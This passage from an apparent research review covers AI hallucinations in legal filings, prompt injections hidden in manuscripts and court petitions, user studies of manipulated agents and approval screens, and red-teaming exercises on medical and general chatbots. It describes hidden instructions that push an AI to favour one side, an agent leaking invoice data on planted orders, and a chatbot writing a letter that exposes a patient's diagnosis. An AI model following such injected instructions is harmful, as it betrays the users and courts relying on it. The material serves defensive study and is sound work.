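The bad correction in *Leiske* made the errors harder to catch. While the quotation marks were there, anyone could search the cited decision for the exact words. Once the firm removed the quotation marks, a reader had to understand the decision to see that it did not support the claim. For instance, the corrected brief still cited a case for a general principle about the financial interests of people who run companies. Will found that the case did not contain that principle and was about using a company's money for personal benefit.

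Some false quotations closely resemble the real text. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the government's lawyer quoted an appeals court as holding that judges reviewing an agency's decision are limited to the records the agency had at the time. The real opinion contained similar words, but the appeals court had written only that review is "typically" limited in this way, and went on to explain why courts often look at other evidence in environmental cases. Someone skimming the opinion for familiar phrases could easily have thought the quotation was accurate.

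Lawyers still cite invented cases, though. In an early 2026 snapshot of the database, Charlotin lists 20 decisions about lawyers dated from 11 to 23 January. Nineteen involved at least one invented case, and nine involved a false quotation or a misrepresented source. The gap may partly reflect which errors are easier to notice. Proving that a case does not exist takes a minute, but showing that a lawyer has misread one may take an argument, and judges were used to lawyers overstating what their sources support long before AI.

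Even research tools built for lawyers make these errors. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who measured hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research tools. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that did not support it. At the lower rate, a lawyer who asked ten questions would have about an 84% chance of getting at least one hallucination, assuming the errors were independent.

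Magesh and colleagues ran their tests in 2024 and deliberately made some questions difficult, so the rates probably overstate how often today's tools fail on routine questions. Specialist tools still appear in the orders, though. Vaquill found a named tool in 117 of the American entries involving lawyers, and roughly 30 to 40 of those named a product sold to lawyers. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an assistant from the company behind the research service Westlaw. The appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal technology companies.

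Mistakes of judgement are even harder to catch by looking things up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) includes arguments that subtly hurt the client among AI's legal errors. Every citation in such an argument could be accurate, and only a lawyer who knows the case would see the problem.

### Fines, courses and certificates

Fines are usually small. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the American entries involving lawyers, and the median was $3,000. These figures mix penalties with orders to pay the other side's costs. The largest was $110,204, in an Oregon case where the fake citations had been deleted but the statements of law that relied on them remained, which the court called a coverup.

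Some judges go further and suspend lawyers. The UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an Alabama case in which the court suspended a lawyer from practising there for three months and removed him and his firm from the lawsuit. In June 2026 another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The judges wrote that lesser sanctions might have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they first tried to correct the errors.

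Judges often impose lighter penalties on lawyers who admit their mistakes. In a Utah case, opposing lawyers found two invented cases and an invented quotation. The judge ordered the two lawyers responsible to complete ethics training but imposed no further fees, because they had sincerely accepted responsibility (Atkins, *Civil Rights Attys Sanctioned After Admitting AI Errors*, 2026). This leniency encourages lawyers to admit errors quickly, which limits the harm to the other side, but it gives them less reason to check citations before filing.

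Many judges now order the lawyers in these cases to take a course, and sometimes fine them too. A Mississippi lawyer had to pay more than $20,000 and take a course on AI hallucinations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mississippi Lawyer to Pay $20,000, Take CLE for AI Missteps* (2025). AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a $1,000 fine and a three-hour course. A California judge fined a lawyer $1,001, ordered him to take a course, and told him to circulate the ruling among his firm's employees, according to Mealey's *Attorney Hit With $1,001 Sanction, CLE For Fake Citations* (2026).

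A course makes most sense for a lawyer who did not understand the risk. It is less suitable for one who understood the risk and filed without checking the cited cases, and proof of attendance doesn't show that a lawyer can recognise a misused case. The other part of the Maine order, which required procedures at the firm, seems better suited to preventing unchecked filings. A useful procedure would name who opens each cited case, and at what stage.

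Some courts require lawyers to certify that they have checked their filings. The Fifth Circuit considered a rule in 2024 that would have required filers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked any AI-generated text for accuracy. It dropped the idea after several people commented that existing rules already required accurate filings. In *Dorsey v. Jones*, a Delaware order, Wright (2025) required certification in a single lawsuit, and the Ninth Circuit imposed it for two years on the firm it sanctioned in June. The UNC Law Library also mentions a state court rule requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited".

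That state rule is worded better than a general promise of accuracy because it covers real cases as well as invented ones. But lawyers already promise reasonable inquiry when they sign a filing, and the Kansas filings contained fabricated authorities despite five signatures. A certificate would probably work better if the lawyer had to attach the passage that supports each citation, much as Judge Wingate's clerks now attach the cases.

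California took a different approach in 2026 with a law against handing core legal work to AI. Such a ban clearly applies to a lawyer who has a chatbot research and write a whole brief. It is harder to apply to a case like *Leiske*, where a lawyer could argue that the tool had only revised his text, even though the final brief made claims about the law that no court had made.

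## Trials of training against deceptive inputs

Since 2025, researchers, lawyers and litigants have hidden instructions in documents to influence any AI that might read them, whereas nobody set out to mislead the AI in the cases over invented citations. There appears to be no published trial in which frontline workers were taught about this kind of prompt injection and then tested on whether they noticed it. The nearest evidence comes from real cases, experiments on warnings and approval screens, and the much larger body of research on phishing training.

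### Hidden instructions in real documents

Some researchers use chatbots to help them review papers submitted to journals. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that authors were hiding instructions to these chatbots in papers they had posted online. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) counts 18 such papers. Some of the instructions were just to give a positive review, and others set out a detailed framework for the assessment.

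One defence of the practice was that the text was a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. The article rejects this defence because the instructions consistently favoured the paper's authors, and a harmless instruction would have caught the same reviewers. Authors can also delete the text before publication, so a published paper may show no sign of it.

By the summer of 2026 the problem had reached an American court, a possibility Schlegel's *Are We Reading the Same Brief?* had raised as a thought exercise. A man representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit filed two documents containing tiny white text that told any AI reading them to take his side. According to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court*, Judge Walter Spader noticed odd stretches of white space while reading the file on paper. The court warned the man about concealed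 text, but he hid more messages in later filings, including a link to a cartoon. He said he had been auditing the court's AI. The judge took away his right to file electronically, so he must now bring paper documents to the clerk's office.

Koebler (2026) reports in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* that the instructions hidden in the filing could not have influenced the judge, because his court does not use AI to process documents. The other side's lawyers were more exposed, since many firms now run incoming documents through AI. An attentive reader can sometimes find white text, as this case shows, but this reader had the unusual clue of a gap on the page, which hidden text doesn't always leave.

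Brazilian courts have dealt with several cases of hidden text aimed at AI systems. In May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas fined lawyers whose petition contained white text addressed to AI systems. OAB-MT, the Mato Grosso branch of Brazil's bar association, says the court discovered the text while analysing the file. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* says the court's AI flagged it and puts the fine at about $16,000. Later that month a São Paulo judge demanded an explanation for hidden instructions in another petition, according to the Instituto dos Advogados Brasileiros' *Prompt injection em petições judiciais* (2026), which says the practice is growing.

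A judge in Paraíba then imposed fines totalling 32,800 reais on one lawyer (PB Agora, *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos*, 2026). In October a Supreme Court justice fined another lawyer 5,000 reais (Maia, *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection*, 2026). These cases show that the practice exists but not how common it is, because courts punish only the attempts that someone finds.

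Among cases outside courts and journals, The Record lists attackers who used prompt injection to steal secrets through GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant. It describes manipulating AI tools that screen job applications as possible "at least in theory". A recruiter would have trouble confirming a real case, since an applicant shortlisted through manipulation would look much like one shortlisted through an ordinary error.

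### How often people notice a manipulated agent

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked 303 online participants to complete three tasks each with an AI agent's help. The nine possible tasks included choosing the best candidate from a set of CVs, writing a medical report and answering emails. The researchers planted an attack in every task. In the hiring task, for example, a hidden note in a document changed the agent's ranking of the candidates. Participants didn't know that the study was about security. Afterwards, the researchers asked them whether they had noticed anything unusual in the agent's output, and counted "unsure" as noticing.

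Of the people who saw only a general notice about risks at the start, 8.6% noticed that something was wrong. The rate was 20.0% among people who saw a small reminder beside every answer, and 25.0% among those who got an alert that interrupted their work when the output was suspicious. Fewer could say what had gone wrong, 2.7% of those who saw the notice and 17.2% of those who got the alerts.

The alerts helped most where people could easily check the output. With alerts instead of the notice, the rate rose from 6.3% to 40% for a cover letter, but only from 9.3% to 15% for the email task. Only about 20 people did each task with alerts, so these figures are rough. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes (101, 103 and 99 in one place, 183, 60 and 60 in another), so it is hard to tell how precise any of the comparisons are.

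Knowing that a mistake would be serious seems to have helped little. Participants rated the medical attack as the most severe of the nine, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed it only 7.3% of the time. People with advanced computing skills did no better than the rest. One participant, an IT professional, said they had been concentrating on solving the problem they were given.

Every task contained an attack, so the experiment can't measure false alarms or rule out that the alerts and reminders only made people more willing to report that something seemed odd.

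Li and colleagues argue that people learn effectively from experiencing a simulated attack, and compare their platform to a flight simulator. In the groups with reminders or alerts, over 90% of those who noticed an attack said they would be more cautious in future. But they didn't face a second attack, so nobody knows whether they would have caught it. Many of those who missed the attacks trusted AI more afterwards, and some took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected. An employer who runs such an exercise would therefore need to show everyone afterwards what they had missed.

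The experiment mostly tested technically experienced people on invented tasks, and only 24 of the 303 participants worked in health care. The agent ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, and a current one may resist some of the attacks. Successful attacks would then be rarer, but no easier for a person to notice.

### What an approval screen shows

Many agents ask for permission before they send a file or message, which gives the worker a chance to stop an attack. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this fails. A user asks an agent to check some invoices and send the auditor only the totals. The agent follows hidden instructions in a supplier's note and copies the full invoice data into a report. It then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so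 the user sees no reason to refuse.

The study tested four versions of the approval screen on 80 unpaid volunteers, who made 12 decisions each. Half of the requests were legitimate and half broke the user's original instructions. The table gives the results, including d′, which measures how well people told the two kinds of request apart, and the criterion, which is negative when people leaned towards approval. Both were calculated from the published counts.

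| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | d′ | Criterion | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | −0.75 | 16 seconds |
| The exact action, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | −0.56 | 23 seconds |
| The same, with the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | −0.35 | 39 seconds |
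| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | −0.19 | 33 seconds |

People with more information became stricter, but they also got better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. They had no lesson beyond two practice trials. Only the evidence in front of them changed, which fits the earlier finding that people reject wrong answers once they can see what is wrong. The gap between the last two screens could be chance, and both groups approved 7 of 30 requests where the violation depended on several linked steps. The researchers call their results exploratory.

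The rarer attacks are, the more legitimate requests people refuse for each attack this caution stops. If one request in 1,000 is unsafe and people behave as they did in the study, replacing the simplest screen with the fullest one would cause about 190 more refusals of legitimate requests for every additional attack it stopped. That may be acceptable for payments or medical records if a refusal only means that the worker opens the file and looks again, but it would be hard to justify for meeting invitations.

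Other studies suggest that watching an agent is hard work. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight tasks on websites themselves and oversaw an agent doing another eight. Some of the sites had designs meant to manipulate users. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, oversight helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and added to their mental load. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents that wrote code with hidden defects. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. These were ordinary faults, and an attacker trying to avoid notice could make the evidence even harder to find.

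### What phishing training has achieved

A phishing email tries to trick its recipient into clicking a link or giving away a password. Employers have trained staff against phishing for years, usually by sending them fake phishing emails and showing a training page to anyone who falls for one. This method, called embedded training, has had poor results in large workplaces.

Lain and colleagues tested phishing training in a large company (*Phishing in Organizations*, 2021). Half of the participants could see a training page after falling for a simulated phishing email, and the other half could not. The training did not improve later detection. In the half with access to the page, 801 people fell for two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other half. Reading the page was voluntary, so the study did not test compulsory training.

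Ho and colleagues' 2025 trial is closer to frontline work, since it took place at UC San Diego Health, a health system with about 19,500 employees. Training there had only a very small benefit.

It is less clear why training would make people worse. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a follow-up study in a partner company, reports that earlier trials of embedded training had conflicting results, and that one suggested explanation for the worst results is that the exercises confused employees. The follow-up found that embedded training could lead to misunderstandings and overconfidence. An employee who sees a reassuring page after clicking may conclude that the company has already dealt with the danger.

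Games have produced much better scores. In *Phishing Awareness via Game-Based Learning* (2025), people who had played a training game scored 85.7% on a phishing quiz, compared with 62.1% for a control group. *ShieldUp!* (2025) describes a pilot of a game that teaches the tactics scammers use. Players got better at identifying scams than people who had read general awareness material, and the improvement lasted at least 21 days. Players were also more suspicious of genuine offers at first, but by the later test this had faded and the improvement on scams remained, which is the result a course on AI should aim for.

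Part of the difference in results between the games and the company trials must come from how people were tested. Someone taking a phishing quiz knows that some messages are fake and has nothing else to do, while an employee at work may be trying to get through 60 unread emails. The games also held people's attention for a whole lesson, whereas many people in Lain and colleagues' trained group never saw the training page, or saw it only after their one mistake. Active practice may well teach more than a page of advice, but a quiz score doesn't measure how much of the lesson people will use while busy with something else.

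AI agents show a similar gap. *ScamWorld* (2026) tested agents on fraudulent websites. They identified 97% of the scams when asked directly whether a site was fraudulent, but stopped and reported the scam only 75% of the time when they were doing a task on the site. The two tests used different instructions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

More encouragingly, Lain and colleagues found that staff reports helped the company detect phishing attacks, even though training had not made individuals harder to fool. A few alert people can protect everyone else if they have an easy way to report a suspicious email. Suppose 100 employees receive the same email and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is over 99%, and the security team can then delete the email from every inbox.

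### Why white text is harder to catch than phishing

People trained to spot suspicious wording have little to examine when white text is used to deceive an AI, because they don't see the text and the AI's summary can look ordinary. A phishing email, by contrast, has to persuade its recipient, who can check the sender's address or ask why the bank would want a password.

Staff reports also protect less against hidden text in a court filing than against phishing, because a phishing campaign usually reaches many people and a filing may have only a handful of readers. If the clerk is the only one who could notice the hidden text, and has a 5% chance of doing so, the office has a 5% chance of catching it.

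The comparison works better for other forms of prompt injection. Anyone who opens the email can see an instruction in plain black type. A clerk can also see an agent's request to send a file, and she could learn to ask whether the request has anything to do with the job she gave the agent. Lessons modelled on the better phishing games might help with these, if they include plenty of harmless emails and requests.

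People can also learn to look for hidden text directly. Copying a whole document into a plain-text editor makes white letters readable, though it won't reveal instructions in images or in every hidden part of a file. CIJMG, the intelligence centre of the Minas Gerais court system, wrote *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026) to alert judges to hidden instructions and help identify them. The courts of Acre adopted that note, along with a security protocol for legal users, in CIJAC's *Nota Técnica 24/2026* (2026). These are sensible materials for a lesson, but a judge with hundreds of files would need software to inspect them all.

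### What builders and workers can each do

The most detailed official advice for courts comes from the Conselho Nacional de Justiça, the council that oversees Brazil's courts. Its *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026) assigns most of the work to the people who build and run the systems. Before a document reaches the AI, software should separate the visible text from anything suspicious, such as white letters, tiny type, hidden layers or unusual metadata. Normally, only the visible text should go to the AI. The software should keep the rest, with a record of the page it came from, because it may be evidence of attempted manipulation.

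The council also wants limits on the tool's output. A summarising tool should fill in set fields, such as the facts, the requests and the disputed points, preferably with a page reference for each. If a tool meant only for summaries produces wording that sounds like a ruling, the system should block it or send it for review. Such filters are good at catching leaked passwords and other output that designers can define in advance, but much worse at catching a subtly slanted summary, which is why the council stresses cleaning the document first.

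Some of this software already exists. *PhantomLint* (2025) presents a tool for detecting hidden prompts in documents, and minutes from Brazil's Superior Court of Justice (STJ), *Ata da Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia* (2026), record that the court is using its AI machines to analyse prompt injection. Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitor behind their approval screen without human reviewers. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and when allowed to block actions, it cut the share of unsafe actions one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%. People with the best version of the screen still approved 24.2% of unsafe requests. The two tests differed, but the results are a reason to use people as a second line of defence.

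TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises developers to treat language models as "inherently confusable deputies". A confusable deputy is an assistant that a stranger can trick into misusing its powers. Employers decide whether to use a language model, and ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* reports that the centre suggests it may be the wrong tool if the risk that remains after every precaution is unacceptable for the system's security.

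Advice for staff is much less detailed. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to train people to treat AI output as untrusted but, like the U.S. Labor Department's framework, does not specify which outputs most need checking. The council in Brazil is more realistic about what people can do. It considers human review central but insufficient, and warns that in busy courts review can become a formality unless reviewers can see the sources, the suspicious passages and the points where the system's output was uncertain.

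Within those limits, a worker still controls some of what the AI reads and does. She can give an agent the three files it needs instead of the whole folder, and keep its ability to send messages turned off while it reads mail from strangers. When the agent asks for approval, she can open the attachment as well as check the recipient's name. If a document comes from someone with a reason to deceive, such as the other side in a lawsuit, she can read the important parts before the summary, so that the summary doesn't determine what she looks for.

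A worker can also warn the AI. In *ScamWorld*, detection of scams rose by 25 percentage points when the user's request included one sentence saying that some websites might be scams and that the agent should check before paying or sharing details. Task completion on legitimate websites fell by 3 points. This is a larger gain with a smaller drawback than most of the training for people has achieved, though the experiment tested fraudulent websites, and an attacker's hidden instruction could conflict with the warning. An employer could add the sentence to every request automatically, so workers wouldn't have to remember it.

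Finally, a worker can report anything odd, such as a summary that omits the main point or an agent that asks to contact someone unconnected with the task. She doesn't need to know whether an attack or an ordinary error caused it, because a technician can examine the file and search other files for the same hidden text. She should keep the original electronic file, since a printout or retyped copy may lose that text. Her employer also has to give her someone to send the file to.

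## What organised testing by non-specialists has found

Workers can look for a tool's faults on purpose, through red teaming, rather than wait for it to produce something odd. Organisers often announce the number of findings, but that number means little by itself because one exercise may count every bad answer while another counts only previously unknown faults.

A finding is useful if other people can reproduce it, it matters in real use, it was not already known, and it leads to a correction. Suppose a social worker acts out a visit and the drafting tool leaves an allergy out of the note. If the tool does this again in similar conversations, she has probably found a fault rather than a one-off slip. The fault matters if clients mention allergies in passing and her colleagues rely on the notes. Her report adds little if the developer already lists the problem, and it makes clients no safer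 unless someone acts on it. Her manager could do that without changing the software, by telling staff to enter allergies by hand.

### Clinicians who tested chatbots

*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise with 80 clinicians, students, engineers and other technical people. Every table had at least one expert in medicine and one in computing. The clinicians suggested realistic and ethically difficult cases, and the technical people suggested how to phrase prompts to test the chatbot's limits. Participants could use invented patient notes or make up their own scenarios. The organisers asked them to write prompts a clinician might really type, and not to tell the chatbot to behave like a racist doctor.

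The researchers put the resulting 376 prompts to four versions of ChatGPT. Participants graded the answers first, then two of six medical students reviewed each answer and a third settled any disagreement. They judged 303 of the 1,504 answers (20.1%) inappropriate because of factual errors, bias, unsafe advice or breaches of privacy. About half of the 303 contained factual errors or invented details. The participants were trying to make the chatbot fail, so the 20.1% is not an error rate for ordinary use.

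A task's error rate was also a poor guide to how much harm its errors could do. Summaries were inappropriate more often than answers about treatment (22.7% compared with 16.1%). But 33 of the 72 inappropriate answers about treatment could have harmed a patient who followed them, compared with 8 of the 39 inappropriate summaries.

Anyone could have caught some of the errors. One version calculated that a teenager whose last period was on 1 September would give birth around 30 November. Other errors required clinical knowledge to spot. One note recorded that a patient was on "SCDs", compression devices that help prevent blood clots, but the chatbot stated that the patient was receiving nothing to prevent them. Another answer ruled out a type of heart attack because a woman's heart tracing lacked the usual sign, although the sign can appear on a later tracing. The chatbot also supported its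 advice on pain with three real articles that had little to do with the patient, which only a reviewer who knew what the articles were about would notice.

Knowing how people ask for things at work also helped the testers. The chatbot said no when they asked directly whether they could leave a patient's health information in a public place. But when a tester asked for a letter giving a diagnosis of brain cancer, to be left in the lobby of the patient's workplace, the chatbot wrote it.

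Some of the bias appeared only when testers compared answers to prompts that were identical except for the patient's race, gender or name. The chatbot listed communication with the patient as a barrier to managing pain only if the patient was Black. Each answer might have looked acceptable alone, which was Parker's worry about bias in social workers' notes. Comparing answers to paired prompts is a practical way to detect such bias.

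The researchers collected only one answer to each prompt from each version, which makes it harder to tell how many of the failures were reproducible. Twelve prompts failed on all four versions and 198 failed on none. If failures had been spread randomly across the prompts, less than one prompt would be expected to fail on all four, so the 12 probably point to real weaknesses. The other 166 failed on some versions but not others, and a single answer is not enough to tell whether a version had a lasting fault or just gave a bad answer that time.

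Chang and colleagues also highlight 81 prompts that GPT-3.5, the oldest version, answered appropriately but at least one of the three newer versions did not. This is weak evidence that the newer versions had got worse, because a single failure among the three was enough for a prompt to be counted. Of the 97 prompts that GPT-3.5 failed, 85 were answered appropriately by at least one newer version.

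Earlier studies had already found racial bias in medical chatbots, so some of the clinicians' findings were not new. The researchers published their prompts for others to reuse, but do not report that OpenAI corrected anything as a result. The failure rates describe the four versions tested, all of which are now old.

The systematic review *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* covers seven studies that used red teaming, including the one by Chang and colleagues. Some teams also included bioethicists, whom Chang and colleagues could not involve in reviewing the answers.

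### The military-medicine exercise

The US Defense Department ran a larger exercise in autumn 2024 with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises tests of AI. More than 200 clinicians and health care analysts tested three popular language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. The Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) reports more than 800 findings of potential biases and vulnerabilities.

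The participants were volunteers who used fictional cases, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare’* (2025). A spokesperson said the findings included demographic bias, but officials disclosed little else.

The 200 people produced 800 findings, about four each, which could be hundreds of separate faults or a few dozen found repeatedly. To judge the exercise, an outsider would need to know how many prompts people tried, who decided what counted as a finding, how many findings someone else reproduced, and how many were new. Neither account gives this information or describes a fault that anyone corrected.

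The exercise may still have been worthwhile. It tested tasks the military might use AI for, and officials planned to turn the results into test sets for judging future products. They were also writing a playbook so that other parts of the department could run similar exercises. But they withheld the models' names, according to DefenseScoop, to prevent bias and keep the data anonymous. It makes sense to hide the names from testers, but because officials also withheld them afterwards, a hospital already using one of the models can't tell whether the findings apply to it.

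### Hackers at DEF CON

DEF CON is a large public hacking conference held every year, and many attendees have years of practice at breaking software, as a job or a hobby. Their results show what skilled outsiders can find, which may be very different from what a ward clerk would find.

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues) describes a challenge held in August 2023, in which participants tried to make models from eight major developers fail in 21 set ways, such as getting facts wrong or showing bias. The organisers scored it like a hacking game. Paras, a practitioner interviewed for the paper, said that a list of set failures helps people know what to test, but that they tend to fall back on it and find more examples of what it already contains. A game of this kind is therefore better at collecting examples of known problems than at discovering new ones.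 The organisers released the conversations as an open dataset, so other people can rerun them.

The 2023 crowd also included community college students. One of them, GNAReddy, asked a model about her small home town in India and got only a general answer. The test required local knowledge that few others in the room had, but no technical skill.

A year later, the organisers were much stricter about evidence. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report in *To Err is AI* that 495 participants tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and submitted 200 reports of flaws. A panel that included institute staff judged whether each flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model's published documentation. The documentation's claims were deliberately too strong, so that participants would have something to disprove.

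The panel sent most reports back at the first stage. The most common problem was that a report gave a single example of a known kind of failure, such as getting the model to produce something harmful, without showing that the failure was systematic. The panel then began paying $50 for interesting single examples and $500 for reports of systematic failures. After the first day, it stopped paying $50 for tricks that got past the safety filter, because participants could mass-produce them.

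The organisers paid $7,400 in total, including a $1,000 bonus for one participant's body of work. If all the other awards were $50 or $500, at most 12 of the 200 reports earned $500. That maximum is more informative than the total number of reports, although a strict panel may also have rejected some real faults that participants lacked the time or tools to document.

The example most relevant to frontline workers came from a policy researcher who was not trying to defeat the filter. The documentation implied that OLMo could give legal advice, so the researcher asked for some, and the model readily gave it, sometimes with wrong or invented content. The problem was reproducible and mattered in real use, and it led the institute to change the documentation to rule out legal advice. The finding was only partly new, because other documentation that the participants hadn't seen already ruled out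 this use.

McGregor and colleagues believe the change makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the mistakes of lawyers who filed invented cases. That seems optimistic, because the model could still give the same bad advice, and many lawyers have filed invented citations after far more prominent warnings than a line in a model's documentation.

The panel also found that when the filter detected a harmful request, the system instructed OLMo to refuse instead of blocking the answer directly, which made the system easier to trick than the panel had expected. A hospital or court should therefore test a tool as its staff will use it, with the same settings and connected software, even if the developer has already tested the underlying model.

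### Students, university staff and the wider public

*Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing* (Guo, Venkit and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest at an American university in late 2023. Over three weeks, 52 students and staff submitted 75 prompts meant to draw biased answers from AI tools. The participants were closer to ordinary users than the DEF CON hackers were, though some studied computer science or cybersecurity.

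The researchers later tested 66 of the prompts on nine models and, using a lenient rule, counted 53 (80.3%) as reproducible. They had rewritten 35 of the prompts as a choice between two answers, and each of these passed if at least one model gave the same answer more than 70% of the time. Each model answered each of these prompts 20 times, so about 32% of them would pass even if every model chose at random. The other 31 prompts were open-ended, and each passed if any model gave a single biased answer.

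A model can answer consistently without being biased. In one prompt, a doctor yells at a nurse "because he was late", and the model must identify who was late. A model that always picks the nurse may associate nurses with men, or its answer may just reflect that people get yelled at for being late. Changing "he" to "she" and comparing the answers would help separate these explanations.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had known about biases like these for years, and do not report that any developer made a correction. The contest was more useful for showing where ordinary people look for bias. One participant with a master's degree in religious studies asked about religion, a subject on which they could recognise a one-sided answer. Another asked for ten love stories and noticed that none was about a gay couple, a pattern that a single story could not have revealed.

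*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three more exercises, all from late 2024 and all involving Humane Intelligence. In the first, any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 did. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser make errors and a film guide reveal spoilers. The 30 highest scorers were then invited to a security conference to test office software that used AI. These 30 came from many backgrounds, but they were chosen for their high scores, so their results don't show what typical office staff would find.

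The third exercise, organised with a Singapore government agency, looked for bias in nine countries and languages. A test written in American English could easily miss an insult that depends on local history. Kennedy and colleagues report that the results provided useful data for building new tests. They argue that public exercises can produce meaningful results on a large scale, but don't say how many faults were found, reproduced by others or fixed by developers.

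The table compares the exercises by the standard for a useful finding.

| Exercise | Reproduced | Matters in real use | New | Led to a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, clinicians and technical staff | 12 of 376 prompts failed on all four versions | Yes, realistic clinical requests | Partly | None reported; prompts published |
| Military medicine, clinicians and analysts | No figure | Yes, two planned uses | No figure | Test sets and a playbook planned |
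| OLMo, mostly hackers | Panel reviewed logged evidence | Panel rejected many as insignificant | Many were known kinds of failure | Documentation changed |
| Guo and colleagues, students and university staff | 53 of 66, by a lenient rule | Some, such as hiring decisions | Mostly known kinds of bias | None reported |
| Kennedy and colleagues, public and selected testers | No figure | Varied, from office software to film spoilers | No figure | Data used for new tests |

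### Whether job knowledge makes up for a lack of testing skill

Practitioners disagree about who should do this work. In the interviews by Singh and colleagues, Paras joked that nobody would pay a billion dollars for his medical AI to make it swear. He was more worried that it would give wrong advice, which he would need medical experts to identify. Roxana, who works in medicine and machine learning, said that a model's score on medical exam questions doesn't reflect the practice of medicine. She thought that people who practise medicine know where a model might help and how it might fail.

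An example in *The PIEE Cycle*, a proposed method for red teaming clinical language models, supports her. A surgeon tells a chatbot that a patient's diabetes is under control and asks whether to go ahead with nose surgery, but the blood test in the same message suggests that it is not. A tester has to understand the blood test to set this trap, and has to know how surgeons talk to make it realistic.

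Grace, who audits algorithms, argued instead that specialists like her are less representative of the people who will use these tools, so asking more typical users would give a better idea of what they will really do.

Zhì, an AI governance expert, was annoyed by a perceived lack of respect for testing as a skill. Zhì said companies were recruiting people "off the street" or experts in other fields, and nobody asked why their results should be valid.

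This objection is weaker for faults that people find than for faults they miss. If a nurse reports that a chatbot overlooked "SCDs" in a patient's notes, an engineer can rerun the notes to check, so her lack of training no longer matters. But if twenty nurses spend an afternoon testing a tool and find nothing, the hospital has learned little, because they may not have known where to look. Pairing clinicians with technical people, as Chang and colleagues did, is a sensible answer to both problems.

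The critics are also right that many findings are trivial or repeated. Will, who works in cybersecurity, told Singh and colleagues that much AI red teaming just looks for ordinary problems that developers should have checked before release. A hospital shouldn't use its nurses' time to discover that a chatbot can't add up days. It could first ask the vendor for routine test results, then ask nurses to try things only nurses would think of. McGregor and colleagues suggest showing participants the reports that have already succeeded, which would reduce duplicates and give newcomers examples.

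Most of the models in these exercises are now out of date, but good tests can be reused on newer models. Chang and colleagues reran their clinicians' prompts on GPT-4o, which came out after the event. An employer could do the same whenever a vendor updates its product, but it should add new prompts each time, because a developer can train a model to pass a published test without fixing the wider problem.

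### Lay people, experts and automated testing

None of the exercises in the table tested lay people, experts and software on the same tool for the same amount of time, so they can't show which finds the most faults. Guo and colleagues compared their participants' strategies with expert strategies described in published research. Both groups gave the AI a role to play or invented a scenario. Only the experts used technical attacks, while the participants relied more on what they knew about society and their own subjects. The two groups therefore search differently, but the comparison doesn't show how many faults either would find.

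Software can try far more prompts than people can. Singh and colleagues describe a study in which Google DeepMind used one language model to write prompts for another. It tested about ten times as many prompts as a study in which Anthropic paid people online to write them. But more prompts don't guarantee more variety. Some of the people Anthropic paid saved time by reusing one template with different words, and Anthropic has noted that automated attacks may be less creative than people's.

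Software also has to evaluate the answers, which is another difficulty. A program can easily detect a swear word, but it won't detect that a summary leaves out "SCDs" if it can't interpret the term. Sam, who works on responsible AI in industry, asked how anyone could trust one model to test another, since a person eventually has to decide what to do about the results.

People and software could share the testing. Once a nurse has noticed the missing treatment, a program could rewrite the note in 200 ways, varying the abbreviations and where they appear, and measure how often the tool leaves the treatment out. The results would also be easier to check, because the program would have a record of what each summary should contain.

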